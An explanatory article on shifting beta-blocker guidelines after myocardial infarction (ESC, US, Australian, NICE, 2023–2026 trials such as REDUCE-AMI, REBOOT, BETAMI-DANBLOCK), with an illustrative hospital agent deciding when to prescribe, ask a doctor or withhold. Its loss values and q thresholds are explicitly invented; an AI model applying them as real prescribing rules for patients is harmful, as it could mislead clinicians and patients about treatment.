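Cardiology guidelines grade recommendations by class. Class I is the strongest, class IIa means doctors should consider a treatment, and class IIb is weaker still. In 2023, the European Society of Cardiology put beta-blockers in class I for patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less and in class IIa for everyone above that. US guidelines supported beta-blockers for all patients.

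In the US, a new guideline by Rao, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2025) replaced the heart-attack guidelines of 2013 and 2014. It gives a class I recommendation to starting a beta-blocker tablet within 24 hours, regardless of ejection fraction, unless the patient has a reason to avoid it. A separate US guideline advises reassessing the drug after a year in stable patients whose hearts pump normally and who have no other reason to take it. Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, notes that the 2025 panel acknowledged REDUCE-AMI but left its recommendations unchanged. Jernberg, who worked on that trial, wants the guidelines to change.

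Other authorities give different advice. The limbic's *Conflicting data support selective approach to beta-blocker use post-MI* quotes Australia's 2025 guideline, which advises doctors to "consider withholding beta-blockers" from patients whose hearts pump normally, who have had their arteries reopened and who take the other recommended drugs. In England, according to Primary Care Notebook's *NICE guidance*, doctors should offer a beta-blocker to all stable patients and consider continuing it for 12 months if the heart's pumping isn't reduced. The December 2024 entry in NICE's log of minor changes only added links, so an agent would be wrong to treat it as a new review of the evidence.

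The European Society of Cardiology's new heart failure guideline, released on August 28, 2026, puts beta-blockers in class I for patients whose ejection fraction is below 50%, even if they have no symptoms yet. But Cosentino and colleagues, who searched the literature until August 31, found that no guideline had yet incorporated REBOOT or BETAMI-DANBLOCK.

Ahmed and colleagues give routine beta-blockers after a heart attack, for patients whose hearts still pump normally, as an example of standard advice that was later withdrawn or narrowed. That is true in Australia, but the US and European heart-attack guidelines had neither withdrawn nor narrowed the advice. A benchmark that marked it as wrong would therefore penalise a model for correctly reporting the US guideline.

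### An agent at four dates

Suppose the invented hospital follows the European guidelines and its agent prepares discharge prescriptions. Two patients are going home after a heart attack, one with an ejection fraction of 60% and the other with 45%. Both have had a blocked artery reopened, and neither has heart failure, chest pain, a heart-rhythm problem or uncontrolled high blood pressure, any of which could justify the drug by itself.

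The chance that current evidence no longer supports the drug for the patient is q. The hospital's clinicians have set a gain of 2 if the drug helps, a loss of 1 if it doesn't, and a loss of 0.2 for asking a doctor. By the thresholds already described, the agent should prescribe the drug without asking if q is below 0.20, ask if q is between 0.20 and 0.90, and leave the drug out if q is above 0.90. These values and every q in the table are illustrative.

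| | March 1, 2024 | May 15, 2024 | September 15, 2025 | October 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-attack guideline in the record | European, 2023 | Same | Same | Same |
| Replacement found | None | None | None | None, but a new heart failure guideline covers the second patient |
| Latest evidence on starting the drug | CAPITAL-RCT, small and inconclusive | REDUCE-AMI | REBOOT, BETAMI-DANBLOCK, pooled analysis for 40% to 49% | Pooled analysis for 50% or more |
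| Ejection fraction 60% | q = 0.10, prescribe | q = 0.50, ask | q = 0.50, ask | q = 0.85, ask |
| Ejection fraction 45% | q = 0.10, prescribe | q = 0.15, prescribe | q = 0.05, prescribe | q = 0.02, prescribe |

### March 1, 2024: before the first large trial

The guideline was less than a year old, so its age gave little reason for doubt, but many of the trials behind it were about four decades old, which gave more. The guideline's search date would not have revealed this, because a panel searching in 2023 would still have found mostly old trials. The agent could have seen in a trial registry that REDUCE-AMI was under way. An unfinished trial doesn't show what the result will be, so it should hardly change q, but the agent should have set an alert for the result.

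The agent should have checked each patient's chart for a reason to avoid the drug, such as a heart block that slows the pulse, and declined to prescribe if it found one. The ejection fraction would not have changed the decision, because the guideline supported the drug both above and below 40%. If neither chart showed a reason to avoid the drug, the agent should have prescribed it for both patients.

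### May 15, 2024: after REDUCE-AMI

The alert would now have brought up REDUCE-AMI, a large trial in a leading journal that found no benefit, which is a clear signal to reassess the advice. The agent should first have checked whether the European Society of Cardiology had responded. It should then have looked up the patient's ejection fraction, which now mattered because the trial enrolled only patients at 50% or more.

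For the patient with an ejection fraction of 60%, the agent should have asked a doctor and included the guideline's wording and the trial's confidence interval. For the patient at 45%, it should still have prescribed the drug. If the chart had no ejection fraction, the agent should have held off prescribing and asked someone to measure it.

An agent that simply followed the newest paper would probably have dropped the drug for both patients. For the second patient, this would have been a mistake, which the agent could have avoided by checking whom the trial enrolled. The same agent might have changed its advice on August 30, 2024, when the European Society of Cardiology (2024) presented ABYSS as support for long-term treatment. But ABYSS tested stopping the drug in people who had taken it for years, so it couldn't show whether a new patient should start.

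A US agent would have faced another difficulty when the new US guideline came out on February 27, 2025. The advice looked new, but the panel's literature search had ended in April 2024, the month REDUCE-AMI appeared. The panel knew about the trial and kept its advice, which is some evidence for it. The guideline and the trial also don't directly contradict each other, because the class I recommendation is about starting treatment within 24 hours and the trial tested years of treatment. The agent should have stored "start early" and "continue for years" as separate claims, and asked a doctor before departing from either.

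Rao and colleagues promised to revise parts of the guideline as important evidence appeared. Eighteen months later, Cosentino and colleagues still described the beta-blocker advice as unchanged, so the promise alone was no reason to lower q.

### September 15, 2025: after the conflicting trials

Two weeks after the August results, an agent that followed the newest paper would have had two papers tied for newest, with opposite conclusions. Its answer might have depended on which one it had saved last.

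For the patient at 45%, the new evidence should have lowered q because the pooled analysis supported the old advice. The agent should have prescribed with more confidence than in 2024, even though the guideline was older by then. For the patient at 60%, REBOOT weakened the case for the drug and BETAMI-DANBLOCK strengthened it. The agent should have rechecked which patients and events each trial counted, but it would still have had no clear answer.

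The agent should have asked the hospital's cardiologists once for a rule covering everyone with a normal ejection fraction, instead of asking about each patient. Their answer should have had an expiry condition. Researchers had registered the pooled analysis for these patients in advance, so the cardiologists could have agreed to reconsider the rule when the analysis appeared. It appeared eight weeks later.

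Secondary sources could also have misled the agent. The American College of Cardiology's *To β or Not to β?* (2026) describes BETAMI-DANBLOCK as showing reduced mortality. In the trial's abstract, 4.2% of patients given the drug died, compared with 4.4% of those not given it, and the clearest difference was in heart attacks. An agent that saved the summary would have recorded a survival benefit that the trial hadn't established. Agents should therefore check the original study before relying on a summary of its results.

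### October 1, 2026: after a guideline revision

The new heart failure guideline strengthened the case for treating the patient at 45%, but it also changed the ejection fraction categories. Guideline Central (2026) explains that "reduced" now extends up to 50% and that the "mildly reduced" category is gone. A saved note reading "class I for reduced ejection fraction" would therefore cover more patients than its source did. The REBOOT paper's title describes its patients as "without reduced ejection fraction", but over a tenth of them would now count as reduced. The agent should store the numerical limits and the guideline that defined them along with the label.

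For the patient at 60%, there was no European revision yet, but researchers on both sides of the 2025 disagreement had come to largely agree. In *Secondary prevention with beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, Munkhaugen, Bakken and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from BETAMI-DANBLOCK, conclude that the drugs don't improve the outlook for patients with normal function and no other need for them. Jernberg reached the same conclusion. If the cardiologists had updated their rule since the pooled analysis, the agent should have followed it. Otherwise, it should have asked them.

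### Where the rules give no clear answer

Whether the agent should ask depends heavily on how much harm an unnecessary beta-blocker does. In REDUCE-AMI, 3.4% of patients on the drug went to hospital for a slow pulse, low blood pressure, fainting or a related problem, compared with 3.2% of those not on it. If the clinicians used this result to set the loss from an unnecessary prescription at only 0.15, asking would never be worthwhile, because it carries a loss of 0.2, and the agent should prescribe without asking until q reached 0.93. At a q of 0.85, it would then keep giving nearly every such patient a drug that probably doesn't help. But hospital admissions don't capture tiredness or dizziness, which could matter a lot to someone who takes the drug for years, and the trials can't establish how much weight to give these effects.

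It is also unclear which q the agent should use. In October 2026, the chance that someone had replaced the European advice for the patient at 60% was close to zero, because the agent had just checked, but the chance that the evidence no longer supported it was high. An agent that must follow the guideline in force would prescribe, while one that judges the evidence would ask. The hospital has to decide how much authority a guideline keeps after the evidence has changed, because estimating q does not settle that question.

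The thresholds also assume that a reviewer knows the right answer, but this question may not have one. In April 2026, *Beta Blockers to Improve Post-MI Outcomes in Patients Without HF* (Roten, Mounsey and Paulus) told family doctors that the evidence was mixed and that they should follow local practice. A doctor can still find out what the patient wants, since some patients may accept side effects for a small chance of avoiding another heart attack and others may not.

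The line at 50% is partly a convention. Cosentino and colleagues point out that the 40% to 49% group comes from how the trials divided their patients, not from a known biological threshold. Someone at 51% probably resembles someone at 49% more than someone at 65%, and a second measurement could put either of them on the other side of the line. For a patient this close to it, the agent should give the doctor the measurement, not just the word "normal", and ask how to proceed.
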